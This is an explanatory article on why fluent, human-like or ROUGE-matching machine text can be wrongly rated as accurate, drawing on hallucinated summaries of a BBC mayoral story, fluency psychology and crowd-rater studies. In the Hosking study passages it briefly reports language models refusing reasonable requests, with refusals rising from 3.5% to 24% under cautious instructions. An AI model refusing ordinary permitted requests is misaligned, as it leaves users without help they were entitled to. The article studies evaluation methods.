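# Fluency, human-likeness and ROUGE as misleading signals of quality in machine-generated text

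## What do fluency, human-likeness and faithfulness mean?

Machine-generated text is writing produced by a computer program, such as a translation, an answer to a question or a summary of a news story. Developers use human raters and automatic scores to judge its quality. Both can give high marks to text that reads well, or that resembles what a person wrote, even when its content is false. Summarisation is convenient for studying this problem because anyone can check a summary against its source document.

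### The London mayoral example

The BBC story *Zac Goldsmith chosen as Conservative London mayoral candidate* reported that Goldsmith, a Conservative MP, had won 70% of the 9,227 votes in an online primary. His main rival was likely to be Labour's Sadiq Khan, Boris Johnson was the mayor, and the Eurosceptic party UKIP had picked Peter Whittle as its candidate. *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (Maynez, Narayan and colleagues, 2020) shows the one-sentence summaries that five systems of the time produced from the article without its opening sentence, with the words that the article does not support in bold.

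| System | Its summary, or the start of it | What the article contains |
|---|---|---|
| PTGEN | "**UKIP leader Nigel** Goldsmith **has been elected as the new mayor** of London…" | Zac Goldsmith, a Conservative, becomes a candidate |
| TCONVS2S | "**Former London mayoral candidate** Zac Goldsmith has been chosen to stand…" | Nothing about an earlier candidacy |
| TRANS2S | "**Former London mayor** Sadiq Khan has been chosen as the candidate…" | Khan is Labour's candidate, with no past as mayor |
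| GPT-TUNED | "Conservative MP Zac **Goldwin's** bid to become **Labour's** candidate in the **2016**…" | The name is Goldsmith, the party Conservative, and the election has no year |
| BERTS2S | "Zac Goldsmith has been chosen to contest the London mayoral election." | The same news in other words |

Maynez and colleagues describe all five sentences as topical and fluent, and say they score well on ROUGE, an automatic measure of overlap with a human-written summary. Four of the sentences read well enough to appear in a newspaper. The PTGEN sentence is less fluent than they suggest, because the phrase "to elect a new Conservative MP" makes it mean that London is choosing a mayor in order to choose an MP.

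### Fluency and human-likeness

Fluency is how grammatical, natural and easy to read a text is, whatever its content, but researchers do not always use the word this way. *The QCET Taxonomy of Standard Quality Criterion Names and Definitions* (Belz, Mille and Thomson, 2025) compares three papers that all report "fluency". One barely defines the term, another uses it to mean that a sentence is grammatical, and the third requires a sentence to be grammatical and to accord "with the correct logic". PTGEN's sentence is grammatical but illogical, so it meets the second paper's definition but not the third's.

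Raters often get no definition of fluency. *Rubrik's Cube* (2025), a paper on rating explanations, reports that machine translation researchers almost never supplied one and left raters to rely on intuition. *A Survey of Evaluation Metrics Used for NLG Systems* (2020) gives a typical question, "How do you judge the fluency of this text?", which raters answer on a five-point scale. The wording doesn't tell them to ignore whether the text is true. Other aspects of quality often go undefined too. *Twenty Years of Confusion in Human Evaluation* (Howcroft, Belz and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 165 papers and found 204 names for aspects of quality, which it reduced to 71 distinct aspects. It found no definition for 279 of the 478 evaluations in those papers.

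Psychologists use a related term, processing fluency, for how easy a text feels to read. That ease varies from reader to reader, whereas fluency in the sense above is a property of the text.

Human-likeness is how readily readers believe that a person wrote the text. *Automating Text Naturalness Evaluation of NLG Systems* (2020) also calls it naturalness, and treats it as the likelihood that a text was written by a person rather than a program. It overlaps with fluency, but a text can have one without the other. A hasty text message with two typos looks human but isn't fluent, and a faultless paragraph can seem machine-made. Neither property indicates whether a text is true, since people often write false sentences. A newspaper reader who noticed the error in "Former London mayor Sadiq Khan" would suspect a careless journalist before a computer.

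### Faithfulness and hallucination

A summary is faithful, or factually consistent, if the source document supports everything in it. In the strict version of this definition, the source must entail every statement in the summary, meaning that if the source is true, the statement must be true too.

A summary can be supported by its source without sharing its wording. The rater guidelines in *Towards Multi-dimensional Evaluation of LLM Summarization across Domains and Languages* (2025) allow paraphrase, omission, broader or narrower terms, facts combined from different passages, and reasonable conclusions, as long as the original meaning is preserved. BERTS2S's sentence is faithful even though it leaves out Goldsmith's party and the size of the win, and a reader has to infer the candidacy itself from the primary vote and the mention of rivals.

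Hallucination is content that the source does not support. Maynez and colleagues count a summary as hallucinated if it contains even one span of words that the source document does not support. They divide hallucinations by where the material comes from. An intrinsic hallucination distorts material from the source, as when TRANS2S wrongly joined "London mayor" and "Sadiq Khan", which both have a basis in the article. An extrinsic hallucination adds material that the source lacks, as PTGEN did with "Nigel".

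Other papers distinguish intrinsic from extrinsic hallucination differently. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) gives as standard the definition that an intrinsic hallucination contradicts the source, while an extrinsic one merely cannot be verified from it. Under that definition, "Former London mayor Sadiq Khan" arguably changes category, because the article names the mayor in office at the time and does not mention earlier ones. *HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) keeps both terms but measures extrinsic hallucination against the model's training data. Counts of extrinsic hallucinations from different papers may therefore not be comparable. For summaries, which always have a source document, the definitions from Maynez and colleagues are the practical ones.

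Most of these errors occur only when a system chooses its own words. An extractive summary consists of sentences or phrases copied from the source, so its fluency comes from the source's writer. An abstractive summary puts the content into new words. The mayoral summaries had to be abstractive because they come from XSum, a dataset that pairs each BBC article with its own introductory sentence. A system has to produce that sentence from the rest of the article, which usually contains nothing suitable to copy.

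### Factuality, and how the properties come apart

A text is factual if its content is true of the world, whether or not the source supports it. *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (2022) points out that some researchers treat the source document as the facts, which makes factuality the same as faithfulness. The year in GPT-TUNED's sentence is a good reason to keep the two separate. The election did take place in 2016, but the date appears only in the opening sentence, which the system did not have. "2016" is therefore a true but unfaithful addition, which Maynez and colleagues call a factual hallucination.

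*FaithBench* (2024) gives the example of a passage that says water has a smell. A summary that says "water is odorless" is correct about water but unfaithful to the passage, while one that repeats the claim about the smell is faithful but false. Checking a summary against its source can therefore catch errors the summariser introduced, but not errors already in the source.

Liu and colleagues try to cover all this with one formula. Let *C(y)* be the set of claims in an output *y*, which a model produced from an input *x*. Let *W* be whatever counts as the truth, and *P* the rule for settling conflicts between sources. A function *T* marks each claim *c* as true, false or unknown, and *y* contains a hallucination if

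*T*<sub>W,P</sub>(*x*, *c*) = false for at least one *c* in *C(y)*.

The formula tests faithfulness when *W* is the source document and factuality when *W* is the world. The article neither gives nor denies the year 2016, so the formula would label the year "unknown" rather than unfaithful, unless one also stipulates that the article is a complete account of the events. Liu and colleagues stipulate this in their own example of a news summary.

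Researchers have not agreed on whether a factual hallucination is a fault, as Maynez and colleagues acknowledge. They accept one if it improves the summary and is true given the document and background knowledge. A good sports report, they argue, draws on an understanding of the game. The problem with their position is that someone who reads only the summary cannot tell which additions are true. GPT-TUNED, for example, added the correct year and a non-existent MP in the same sentence.

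Fluency is just as distinct from faithfulness. In *SummEval*, a collection of rated summaries, Fabbri, Kryściński and colleagues print several summaries of a story about a guard at Buckingham Palace who slipped on a manhole cover while a tourist filmed him. One system wrote that "the entire incident was caught on a manhole cover", which is fluent but makes no sense. The same summary introduces the tourist and continues "he lost his footing", as if the tourist had fallen. Another system had the guard drop his rifle twice in one sentence and the incident "caught on camera camera camera". Expert judges marked the first summary down for its content and hardly at all for its fluency. They did the reverse with the second, which is clumsy but accurate.

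### How people and programs evaluate summaries

Whether an evaluation catches these errors depends largely on what the evaluator can compare the summary with. Belz and colleagues classify aspects of quality by whether evaluators judge the output alone, against the input, against a target output, or against something external. *The Human Evaluation Datasheet 1.0* (2021), a form for documenting experiments, has researchers record much the same distinction.

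The simplest method is an overall rating, one score for the whole summary. In *Revisiting the Gold Standard*, Liu, Fabbri and colleagues (2022) show that the same score can reflect different judgments. They collected scores from 1 to 5 in three ways. In the first, raters saw only the summary and gave their general preference. In the second, they had the source document and judged whether the summary covered the important information. In the third, they had a reference, which is a model answer usually written by a person, and judged how similar the summary's content was to it.

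They also used a more mechanical protocol. The researchers split the reference into a set *A* of small facts, and raters marked which of them, *A<sub>s</sub>*, appear in the summary *s*. The basic score is the share they found:

*f(s, A)* = |*A<sub>s</sub>*| / |*A*|.

Suppose the BBC's opening sentence, the reference in the mayoral example, contains three facts: Goldsmith will run in the London mayoral election, he is a Conservative, and the election is in 2016. BERTS2S's faithful sentence scores 1/3. A sentence that included all three facts but also falsely called Goldsmith the leader of UKIP would score 3/3, because the formula doesn't penalize invented facts.

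In a pairwise preference test, a rater sees two outputs, with or without the source, and picks the better one. Howcroft and colleagues counted 72 relative judgements, the category that includes pairwise preferences, against 207 direct ratings. A pairwise preference doesn't record the rater's reasons. For example, a rater can sensibly prefer TRANS2S's sentence about Khan to PTGEN's muddled one about Nigel Goldsmith, even though both are false.

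Ratings by dimension ask for the reasons separately. Fabbri and colleagues gave their judges the article and five summaries at a time, the reference among them, and asked for a score from 1 to 5 on each of four dimensions:

- **Relevance:** the summary selects the important content of the source and leaves out the rest.
- **Consistency:** the summary contains only statements that the source entails. This is faithfulness under another name.
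- **Fluency:** the individual sentences are well formed and free of errors that make them hard to read.
- **Coherence:** the sentences together build an organised account and are not just a heap of related information.

Judging relevance and consistency requires the source document, while fluency and coherence can be judged from the summary alone. *Re-Examining Summarization Evaluation across Multiple Quality Criteria* (Ernst, Shapira and colleagues, 2023) makes the related point that a judgement of fluency should not depend on the reference. More than one dimension is needed because, without "Former London mayor", the sentence about Khan would be faithful but would still miss the news, which was about Goldsmith. None of the four dimensions covers factuality.

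Automatic metrics also differ in what they compare the output with. A reference-based metric measures how closely the output resembles a reference. ROUGE, the best known, is a family of such metrics that count shared words and word sequences. BERTScore uses a language model to match similar words as well as identical ones. Neither uses the source document. A source-based metric compares the summary with the source and needs no reference. For instance, it may estimate the probability that the document entails the summary. Maynez and colleagues warn that this is easy to game, since a document always entails its own first sentence, even if that sentence is a poor summary. A language-model judge is a language model prompted to score or rank outputs. Its prompt can include the source, a reference or both, which determines what it can check the output against.

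| Method | Text available besides the summary | How "Nigel Goldsmith" could come to light |
|---|---|---|
| Overall rating of the summary alone | None | The rater happens to follow British politics |
| Overall rating with the source | Source document | The rater looks up the name |
| Pairwise preference | A rival summary, sometimes the source | The rival has the right name, or the rater looks it up |
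| Fluency or coherence rating | None needed | It should not, as the name is perfectly good English |
| Consistency rating | Source document | The rater looks up the name |
| Reference-based metric | Reference | "Nigel" does not match "Zac", at the cost of one word |
| Source-based metric | Source document | The score drops because the article does not support the name |

A rater who has the source article has what they need to catch the error. Why, then, does good prose lead people to give wrong content higher marks, even when they have been told to judge the content? And if a reference-based metric doesn't use the source document, what can we learn from a text's similarity to the reference about its faithfulness to the source?

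## Why do readers take fluent text to be accurate?

Readers can tell at once that "Former London mayor Sadiq Khan has been chosen as the candidate" is good English. Finding out that the claim is false takes longer, and many readers never do. There are three common explanations for why they believe it. Psychologists have found that ease of reading can make a claim feel true. Facts also take more effort to judge than grammar, because a grammatical error is visible on the page while a reader has to look up a factual one. Economists add that good prose used to take skill, so readers could infer something about the writer from it until machines could produce it easily. All three explanations could apply to the same reader.

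### Ease of reading

The first research on this question studied repetition. Hasher, Goldstein and Toppino (1977) had students rate plausible but obscure statements as true or false on three occasions, two weeks apart. Truth ratings rose for statements repeated each time, whether or not they were true, and stayed the same for statements that appeared only once. Psychologists call this the truth effect. In a meta-analysis of 51 studies, Dechêne and colleagues (2010) estimated its size at a little under half a standard deviation.

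Repetition may also affect belief for a reason other than ease, because a person who half remembers a statement may think it came from a reliable source. Reber and Schwarz (1999) avoided this problem by showing each statement only once. They printed statements of the form "Osorno is in Chile" in colours that were either easy or harder to read against a white background. Participants judged the easily read statements true more often than chance, and the others at about chance level. The colour of the print has nothing to do with geography or the writer's skill, so this is good evidence that processing fluency affects belief by itself.

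It is less clear how far the result applies to a paragraph of machine-written prose. The statements were single sentences that participants could not check, and what made them easier to read was the printing, not the wording. For longer texts, *When Readability and Source Retention Diverge* (Mao, Shi and colleagues, 2026) offers some evidence, citing research in which greater readability increased readers' confidence in financial disclosures. *ConSiDERS-The-Human Evaluation Framework* (Elangovan, Liu and colleagues, 2024) attributes the confusion of fluency with truth to a halo effect, in which an overall impression influences people's judgments of separate qualities. This effect should also raise their ratings of a fluent text's completeness and usefulness.

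### The cost of checking

The second explanation is that readers notice clumsy wording more easily than false claims, even if fluency doesn't make them trust a text more. Anyone can see that "camera camera camera" is a mistake, but only someone who has the article or knows something about London politics can see that Khan had never been mayor. Readers therefore mark clumsy text down for obvious faults but don't mark down fluent false text, because they miss its errors.

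Older research on machine translation fits this account. Martindale and Carpuat, as summarised by Mao and colleagues, found that users reacted strongly to clumsy translations but much less to fluent ones that didn't convey the full meaning. Not checking can also be a reasonable choice. Someone who skims fifty summaries a day can't look up every name in them, and if most of the summaries are right, the time is better spent on something else.

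### Polish as a signal

The third explanation comes from the economist Michael Spence, who in the 1970s modelled how employers judge applicants whose ability they can't observe. A qualification can reveal ability, even if it teaches nothing, as long as able people find it easier to get. Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond "Made with AI"*, apply the idea to prose. Let *b* be the value to a writer of having readers' trust, and let *c*<sub>1</sub> and *c*<sub>2</sub> be the cost of producing polished text for a competent and an incompetent writer. Polish distinguishes the two if

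*c*<sub>1</sub> < *b* < *c*<sub>2</sub>,

because only the competent writer then finds it worth the effort. Economists call this a separating equilibrium. Language models push both costs close to zero, so both writers produce polished text and readers can no longer tell them apart, which is a pooling equilibrium.

Galdin and Silbert (2025) looked for this change on Freelancer.com, where people apply for jobs with short written proposals. Before language models arrived, employers were willing to pay more for workers whose proposals addressed the particular job, but afterwards they were not. The study measured how well a proposal fitted the job, which isn't quite fluency, but both used to take effort. Employers on such a site are also unusually well placed to learn from experience, because they hire repeatedly and find out whether the work was good, whereas someone who reads a wrong summary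 of the news may never find out that it was wrong.

### Telling the explanations apart

The three explanations make different predictions about what should change a reader's mind.

| Change to the text or its setting | Ease feels like truth | Checking costs too much | Polish signals skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Print the same words in a faint colour | Belief falls | No change | No change |
| Use polished but difficult scholarly prose | Belief falls | No change, unless the facts become harder to check | Belief rises |
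| Announce that a machine wrote the text | Fluent text keeps its advantage over clumsy text | No change | Fluent text loses its advantage |
| Put a readable source beside the text | Easier text keeps some advantage | Readers notice factual errors | Polish matters less, as readers have better evidence |

A clean test would present the same claims in fluent and clumsy prose, make half of them false, and vary who the text is attributed to and whether a source is available. Each of the recent experiments does part of this, but none varies fluency alone.

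### When readers have nothing to check against

Zhang and colleagues recruited 81 people online and gave each three short summaries, on silk, matcha and quantum computing. None of the participants had expert knowledge of these subjects. They rated each summary from 0 (completely fabricated) to 10 (completely factual). Some summaries were true, and the researchers made up others to match them in length, tone and scholarly style. One of the made-up summaries described silk production under a fictional "Hua Dynasty", and another involved an invented molecule, "Theanine-B".

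When the summaries were unlabeled, participants rated the fabrications 6.28 on average and the true text 5.78. The *p*-value was .43, so a gap at least this large would occur 43% of the time if readers did not distinguish between the two.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that participants could not tell truth from fabrication, but a non-significant difference doesn't prove that the ratings were equal. Working back from the *p*-value gives a 95% confidence interval that runs roughly from a 1.7-point advantage for the fabrications to a 0.7-point advantage for the truth. This makes a large advantage for the truth unlikely. To show that the ratings were practically equal, the researchers would have had to choose a difference too small to matter, such as half a point, and find that the whole interval fell within it.

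The comparison also confounds accuracy with topic, because everyone who rated an unlabelled true summary read about quantum computing, while the unlabelled fabrications were about silk and matcha. To a layperson, qubits in superposition may sound less believable than an empress improving how cocoons are unwound.

More importantly, all the summaries were equally fluent. Without a clumsy version of the Hua Dynasty story, there is no way to know how much its good prose contributed to its rating. Participants' comments suggest that it contributed something, since one wrote of judging accuracy by "how the text was worded and flowed". But people who know little about Chinese history and have no source to consult would probably struggle to judge the accuracy of a clumsy version too, as we would expect if ratings depend on how hard a text is to check.

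Some participants saw a banner saying that AI had made the text. If they had been trusting polish as a sign of skill, the banner should have lowered their ratings of both true and false summaries. Fabrications averaged lower with the banner (5.04) than without it, but true summaries averaged higher (6.70). Zhang and colleagues describe the banner as a penalty on accurate text. Their own averages don't show one, although the topics again differ between the groups. Altay and Gilardi (2024), whom they cite, provide better evidence for a penalty. In those experiments, AI labels made news headlines seem less accurate even when the headlines were true or a person had written them. The signalling explanation predicts this result, but a general distrust of AI could also produce it.

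A third display showed participants how many of a summary's claims had evidence behind them, for instance "5/5". Ratings of fabrications dropped to 3.93 and ratings of true summaries rose to 8.08, a gap of 4.15 points, or 1.82 standard deviations. The researchers set this display by hand so that it was always right, and they call the result an upper bound.

The metric that is supposed to drive the display did far worse. It searches the web for support for each claim, and lowers the score if a model contradicts itself across five answers to the same question. Zhang and colleagues tested it on 200 answers from GPT-4o mini, a 2024 model, after a language-model judge had marked 41 of them as hallucinations. The probability that the metric gave a randomly chosen good answer a better score than a randomly chosen bad one was 0.535, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. Web support alone scored 0.47,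 since many pages can repeat a popular misconception. The check for contradictions did a little better, at 0.60.

Readers changed their ratings a great deal once the display gave them something besides the prose to judge by, which suggests that fluency's influence on them wasn't very strong. However, they hadn't checked any facts themselves. They had replaced one quick cue with another, and would presumably have followed a wrong display just as readily.

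### When the source is on the screen

Mao and colleagues told 306 people that they were testing a system that translated English into Chinese and back. The original English appeared next to the result, so readers could check one against the other. In fact, the researchers had prepared all the texts in advance. ChatGPT had written an easy paraphrase of each original, and a researcher had then made a more faithful version by restoring what the paraphrase had simplified or left out.

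Half of the originals were stories suitable for primary school pupils, with sentences of about 15 words. The others came from an old translation of Marcus Aurelius's *Meditations*, with sentences of about 72 words. Participants compared each result with its original and rated its quality from 1 to 7.

| Original text | Easy paraphrase | More faithful version | Difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
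| Simple stories | 5.27 | 5.85 | 0.58 (0.25 to 0.92) |
| Marcus Aurelius | 5.21 | 5.23 | 0.02 (−0.38 to 0.41) |

The easy paraphrase won neither comparison, which suggests that ease of reading was not all that mattered to readers. With the simple stories, they preferred the version that kept more of the original, even though it was somewhat harder to read. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that smooth prose simply stops people from using their judgment.

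With Marcus Aurelius the preference disappeared, although there were more differences to notice. The easy paraphrase and its original shared only 14% of their combined content words, against 45% for the faithful version. Shared words are a crude measure of meaning, but two automatic measures of similarity and translation quality also favoured the faithful version. A straightforward explanation is that two versions of a 72-word sentence about Stoic ethics are harder to compare than two children's stories. Processing fluency could also have contributed, if readers noticed the missing content but liked the easier prose enough to make up for it. A single rating of overall quality can't separate these possibilities.

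The study has other weaknesses. It used only two texts of each kind, and the simple and complex texts differed in genre, age and length as well as difficulty. The researchers tested the two versions in separate periods between August 2023 and February 2025, so they did not randomly assign participants to a version. The interval for Marcus Aurelius is consistent with a modest preference either way, but not with one as large as the average preference with the simple stories.

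### When machines rewrite the text

A more polished text can also be a poorer one. In *Lost Before Translation*, Ghafouri and Ferrara (2026) passed texts through a chain of copies of Google's Gemini 3.0 Flash. At each of 100 steps, one copy received the text and was told to share the important parts with the next. A last step rewrote the result for a human reader. For each kind of text, about 200 people then read either originals or final versions.

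Two of the texts were about artificial sweeteners and weight, one full of hedges and the other very assertive. After the 100 steps, readers' credibility ratings on a scale from 1 to 7 rose from 3.78 to 4.42 for the hedged text and from 3.42 to 4.31 for the assertive one. Trust rose by similar or larger amounts, but readers' willingness to use sweeteners did not rise in either case.

Ghafouri and Ferrara suggest that polish explains this, but their experiment can't show what fluency did on its own, because the chain changed tone and wording together. The originals they wrote for the experiment were peculiar, ranging from texts in which every claim was "speculative" to texts that called the benefits of sweeteners a "mathematical fact". The chain moved all of them towards a moderate tone. A sensible reader should trust a moderate text about sweeteners more than one that claims mathematical certainty,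 and participants did say that the rewritten texts expressed a more appropriate level of confidence.

Ghafouri and Ferrara also tested memory, using a different text. Readers of a news story about library renovations answered 81% of factual questions correctly after the original and 42% after the rewritten version, mainly because the facts were gone. The chain had cut the story from 195 words to about 50, and only 2% of those who read the short version knew how many jobs the project would create. They noticed that information was missing, and gave the short version 2.86 out of 7 for providing enough information, compared with 3.49 for the original.

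Readers also rated a rewritten discussion of a controversial campus speaker as much less balanced than the original, and rewritten emotional posts as less genuine. A strong halo effect should have raised these ratings along with credibility. The texts differed, so this is not a direct test, but it suggests that readers can like the sound of machine prose and still notice what it lacks.

People may also remember false information as part of the original text. In *Slip Through the Chat*, Pataranutaporn, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues had 180 people read an article. Some then read an honest or misleading summary of it, while others discussed it with an honest or misleading chatbot. The memory test asked whether 15 points, five of them misinformation, had appeared in the article, according to PsyPost's *Conversational AI can increase false memory formation by injecting slight misinformation*.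 The misleading chatbot produced more false memories than the misleading summary. The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of fluency because it had no clumsily written summary for comparison. If anything, the difference between the chatbot and the summary suggests that the conversation itself was a cause.

The same limitation applies to *Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration* (Teng, Tan and colleagues, 2026), a trial with 111 medical students. Misleading AI explanations made the students' diagnoses less accurate, while correct explanations brought no significant improvement over having none. This shows that plausible false text can do harm, even to people with some training, but neither experiment was designed to measure how much of the text's plausibility comes from its prose.

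### A bias or a sensible habit?

Whether it is a mistake to rely on fluency depends on how well fluency goes together with truth. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief in the light of evidence, makes this exact:

*P*(true | fluent) / *P*(false | fluent) = [*P*(true) / *P*(false)] × [*P*(fluent | true) / *P*(fluent | false)].

The left side is the odds that a fluent text is true. The first fraction on the right is the odds before anyone looks at the prose, and the second is how much fluency changes those odds.

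Suppose that 90% of accurate texts are fluent but only 45% of inaccurate ones are, because writers who are careless with facts also tend to write careless sentences. Fluency then doubles the odds that a text is accurate. A reader who starts at even odds should give a fluent text a two-thirds probability of being accurate, and it would be unfair to call this a bias. Now suppose that a language model writes every text, and that 99% of its texts are fluent whether or not they are accurate. Fluency then carries no information about accuracy. A reader who keeps the old habit will still give two-to-one odds that a fluent text is accurate, even when only half of such texts are.

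Readers don't need to distrust everything a machine writes. If a model gets 95% of its summaries right, believing them is usually reasonable, but the quality of the prose won't help readers find the 5% that are wrong.

Evidence suggests that people learn this habit and can change it. After Unkelbach (2007) trained participants on statements where the easy-to-read ones were mostly false, they judged easy statements false more often than difficult ones. The employers on Freelancer.com seem to have adjusted too. In both cases people found out how their earlier judgments had turned out. General warnings don't provide that feedback, and people who receive them still have to work out which articles are wrong. Spearing and colleagues (2025), cited by Zhang and colleagues, found that warning people about AI's mistakes lowered their trust in the system but did not stop them relying on particular misleading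 articles.

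## How much do fluency and tone shift evaluators' ratings?

Raters have more reason to check a summary than someone skimming the news, because developers pay them to judge and use their scores to rank AI systems and sometimes to train them. They may still give good scores to well-written text with false content because they miss an error or consider it unimportant. Their general impression of the text may also influence their score for a particular quality such as accuracy, which is called the halo effect.

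An average score rarely reveals which of these happened. If a share *q* of raters notice an error and each of them takes off *d* points, the average falls by

*q* × *d*.

An error lowers the average rating by the same amount whether every rater notices it and deducts half a point or a quarter of raters notice it and deduct two points. Giving raters more time to check would raise *q*, the share who notice the error, but not *d*, the number of points they deduct. Telling them to treat false statements as serious would raise *d* but might not change *q*.

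### Clumsy answers and false answers

Machine translation researchers have long scored fluency separately from adequacy, which is how much of the original's meaning a translation keeps. In Martindale and Carpuat's *Fluency Over Adequacy* (2018), the pilot survey behind the finding about clumsy translations, poor fluency bothered users much more than lost meaning did. People who rely on machine translation often can't read the original, so *q* is bound to be low for errors of meaning.

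In *Style Over Substance*, Wu and Aji (2023) planted errors in chatbot answers. They had GPT-4 write 12 versions of an answer to each of 40 general questions, and edited by hand any that lacked the intended mistakes. For a question about how to deal with stress, the version with major factual errors recommended ten cups of coffee a day and "Floga", a combination of flute-playing and yoga. The ungrammatical version gave sound advice in phrases like "get with plenty sleep".

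Two groups of people compared the answers in pairs, picking the better one or declaring a tie. One group was 377 crowdworkers, who do small paid tasks online, in this case through Amazon Mechanical Turk. The other was 20 people with master's degrees from English-speaking countries, whom Wu and Aji call experts. The choices produced Elo ratings, a system from chess. If two answers have ratings *R<sub>A</sub>* and *R<sub>B</sub>*, the expected score of *A* against *B* is

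*E<sub>A</sub>* = 1 / (1 + 10<sup>(*R<sub>B</sub>* − *R<sub>A</sub>*)/400</sup>),

where a win counts as 1 and a tie as a half. The percentages below apply this formula to the ratings, and give the expected score of the correct, full-length answer against each flawed one.

| Flaw in the answer | Crowd rating | Correct answer's score, crowd | Expert rating | Correct answer's score, experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
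| None | 1091 | – | 1162 | – |
| One minor factual error | 1074 | 52% | 1137 | 54% |
| Spelling mistakes | 1041 | 57% | 1138 | 53% |
| Several minor factual errors | 1032 | 58% | 1024 | 69% |
| Several major factual errors | 1025 | 59% | 892 | 83% |
| Grammatical mistakes | 1015 | 61% | 1108 | 58% |
| Correct but half the length | 970 | 67% | 1029 | 68% |

Wu and Aji conclude that factual errors lower an answer's rating less than brevity or bad grammar does. The crowd's ratings support this for brevity, but for grammar the gap is only ten points, which could easily be chance even with 880 comparisons per version. The experts, however, rated answers with major factual errors far below both short answers and those with bad grammar. They made only 200 comparisons in total, about 33 per version, so the smaller gaps in their ratings are weak evidence. GPT-4 and Claude-1, which judged the same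 pairs, both rated answers with bad grammar below those with major factual errors.

In the crowd's column, no flaw had much effect. Crowdworkers favoured sound advice over advice like Floga only 59% of the time. If they had read closely and simply liked polished prose, they should have marked ungrammatical answers down heavily, but they didn't. A reluctance to read seems a better explanation than a taste for good prose, because careless clicking would pull every percentage towards 50%, and the flaw that affected their choices most was brevity, which is visible without reading the answer.

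Wu and Aji then asked for separate ratings of accuracy, helpfulness and language. For accuracy, the crowd rated short answers with major errors 955 and short correct ones 963. They did not do much better on language, rating correct answers 1036 and ungrammatical ones 991. The experts did distinguish accurate answers from inaccurate ones, though not perfectly. In the abstract of the 2025 version, Wu and Aji acknowledge that separate questions did not significantly improve the crowd's evaluations. We should expect this if the crowd hadn't noticed the errors, because a separate question about accuracy helps when a rater has noticed an error but forgiven it for the sake of the rest of the answer.

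### What an overall score leaves out

Planted errors may be more glaring, or more frequent, than the ones models make by themselves. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, studied 900 texts without planted errors: news summaries, product descriptions and answers to how-to questions, from four language models and from human-written references. One group of crowdworkers marked whether each text contained any of ten kinds of error:

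- harmful content
- bad grammar or spelling
- acting like a person, or offering to do things a chatbot can't
- repetition
- refusing a reasonable request
- wrong format or length
- irrelevance
- factual error
- inconsistency with the request, which for a summary means unfaithfulness
- self-contradiction

A different group scored the texts from 1 to 5 on whatever they thought important. Hosking and colleagues then estimated how many points each kind of error cost. Let *e<sub>k</sub>* be 1 if a text contains error *k* and 0 if it doesn't. The predicted score is

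*s* = *b* − Σ *w<sub>k</sub>e<sub>k</sub>*,

where *b* is the score of an error-free text and *w<sub>k</sub>* is the cost of error *k*. They chose the weights by Lasso regression, which minimises the squared errors of prediction plus a penalty, α Σ |*w<sub>k</sub>*|, with α set to 0.01. The penalty shrinks all the weights and turns the weakest into exact zeros.

Lasso gave nonzero weights to six kinds of error. Refusals lowered ratings the most, while factual errors and inconsistency lowered them much less. Bad fluency got a weight of zero, but raters may well have minded it. Only about 1% of the texts had fluency errors, and Lasso shrinks the weights of rare errors more. In its usual form, it takes roughly α / [*p*(1 − *p*)] points off the weight of an error that occurs in a share *p* of texts independently of other errors. When *p* is 1%, that is a whole point on a five-point scale, so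 a grammatical mistake could have lowered a rating by nearly a point and still received a weight of zero. Refusals were also rare, at about 2% of texts, but had the largest weight even after this reduction.

The low weight of factual errors is harder to interpret, because it could reflect a low *q* or a low *d*. A refusal is easy to see, but finding a wrong fact takes a search, and nobody had told the people giving overall scores to do one. The crowdworkers who marked errors agreed less about factual errors (0.64, where 1 is perfect agreement) than about refusals (0.94). It would also be reasonable to penalize factual errors less, because a how-to guide with one wrong detail may still be useful, while a refusal gives the user nothing.

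### Confident text

Hosking and colleagues ran a second experiment that tested more directly whether evaluators notice errors. They collected 1,500 texts from models, some with no style instruction and the rest with a hidden one. The hidden instruction asked for a "cautious, defensive and uncertain" response, an authoritative and persuasive one, simple language, or complex language. Crowdworkers again marked the errors, and the researchers checked a sample of 300 texts themselves. The figures below exclude refusals.

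| Instruction | Factual errors: crowd | Factual errors: researchers | Inconsistency: crowd | Inconsistency: researchers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% | 8.5% | 14.6% |
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% | 5.0% | 15.2% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% | 2.6% | 19.3% |
| Simple language | 5.1% | 25.0% | 4.1% | 16.7% |
| Complex language | 4.4% | 18.6% | 2.4% | 10.2% |

The crowd marked fewer factual errors in assertive texts than in cautious ones, although the researchers found more in the assertive texts. Even if every error the crowd marked was real, they caught less than a tenth of the factual errors in assertive texts, compared with more than half in cautious ones. Complex language had no comparable effect on how many factual errors they marked.

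These crowdworkers were told to look facts up on Wikipedia or Google, but they probably didn't look up much. They earned 60p for each pair of texts and a median of more than £13 an hour, so a typical rater spent less than three minutes on a pair. In that time they had to read the prompt, which could be a whole news article, then read both texts and check each for seven kinds of error.

It is less certain how much of the effect is due to tone alone. The cautious texts tended to be shorter and contain fewer facts, which makes them quicker to check. One began with a disclaimer of limited knowledge about making sloe gin, which would encourage readers to look for mistakes. The researchers' percentages also come from only 50 to 60 texts per instruction, so 24.6% is about 14 texts. The researchers could also see the tone of what they were checking. The true error rate may not rise with assertiveness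 at all. The decline in the errors the crowd marked is better supported, since the crowd rated several times as many texts.

Overall quality scores also correlated with assertiveness (0.68) and complexity (0.53). The 0.68 doesn't measure how much raters reward a confident tone, because good answers may also sound more confident, as Hosking and colleagues acknowledge. The rating form also called the scale "Persuasiveness" and asked how "assertive and persuasive" each text was, and a persuasive product description is presumably a good one. When the researchers asked for assertive text, quality scores rose only slightly above the baseline. Asking for cautious text produced the worst scores, but it also raised refusals from 3.5% to 24%, and raters dislike refusals.

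This evidence is only about tone. The models wrote fluently whether or not they sounded confident, so neither experiment measured how much fluency raises a score.

### A general impression

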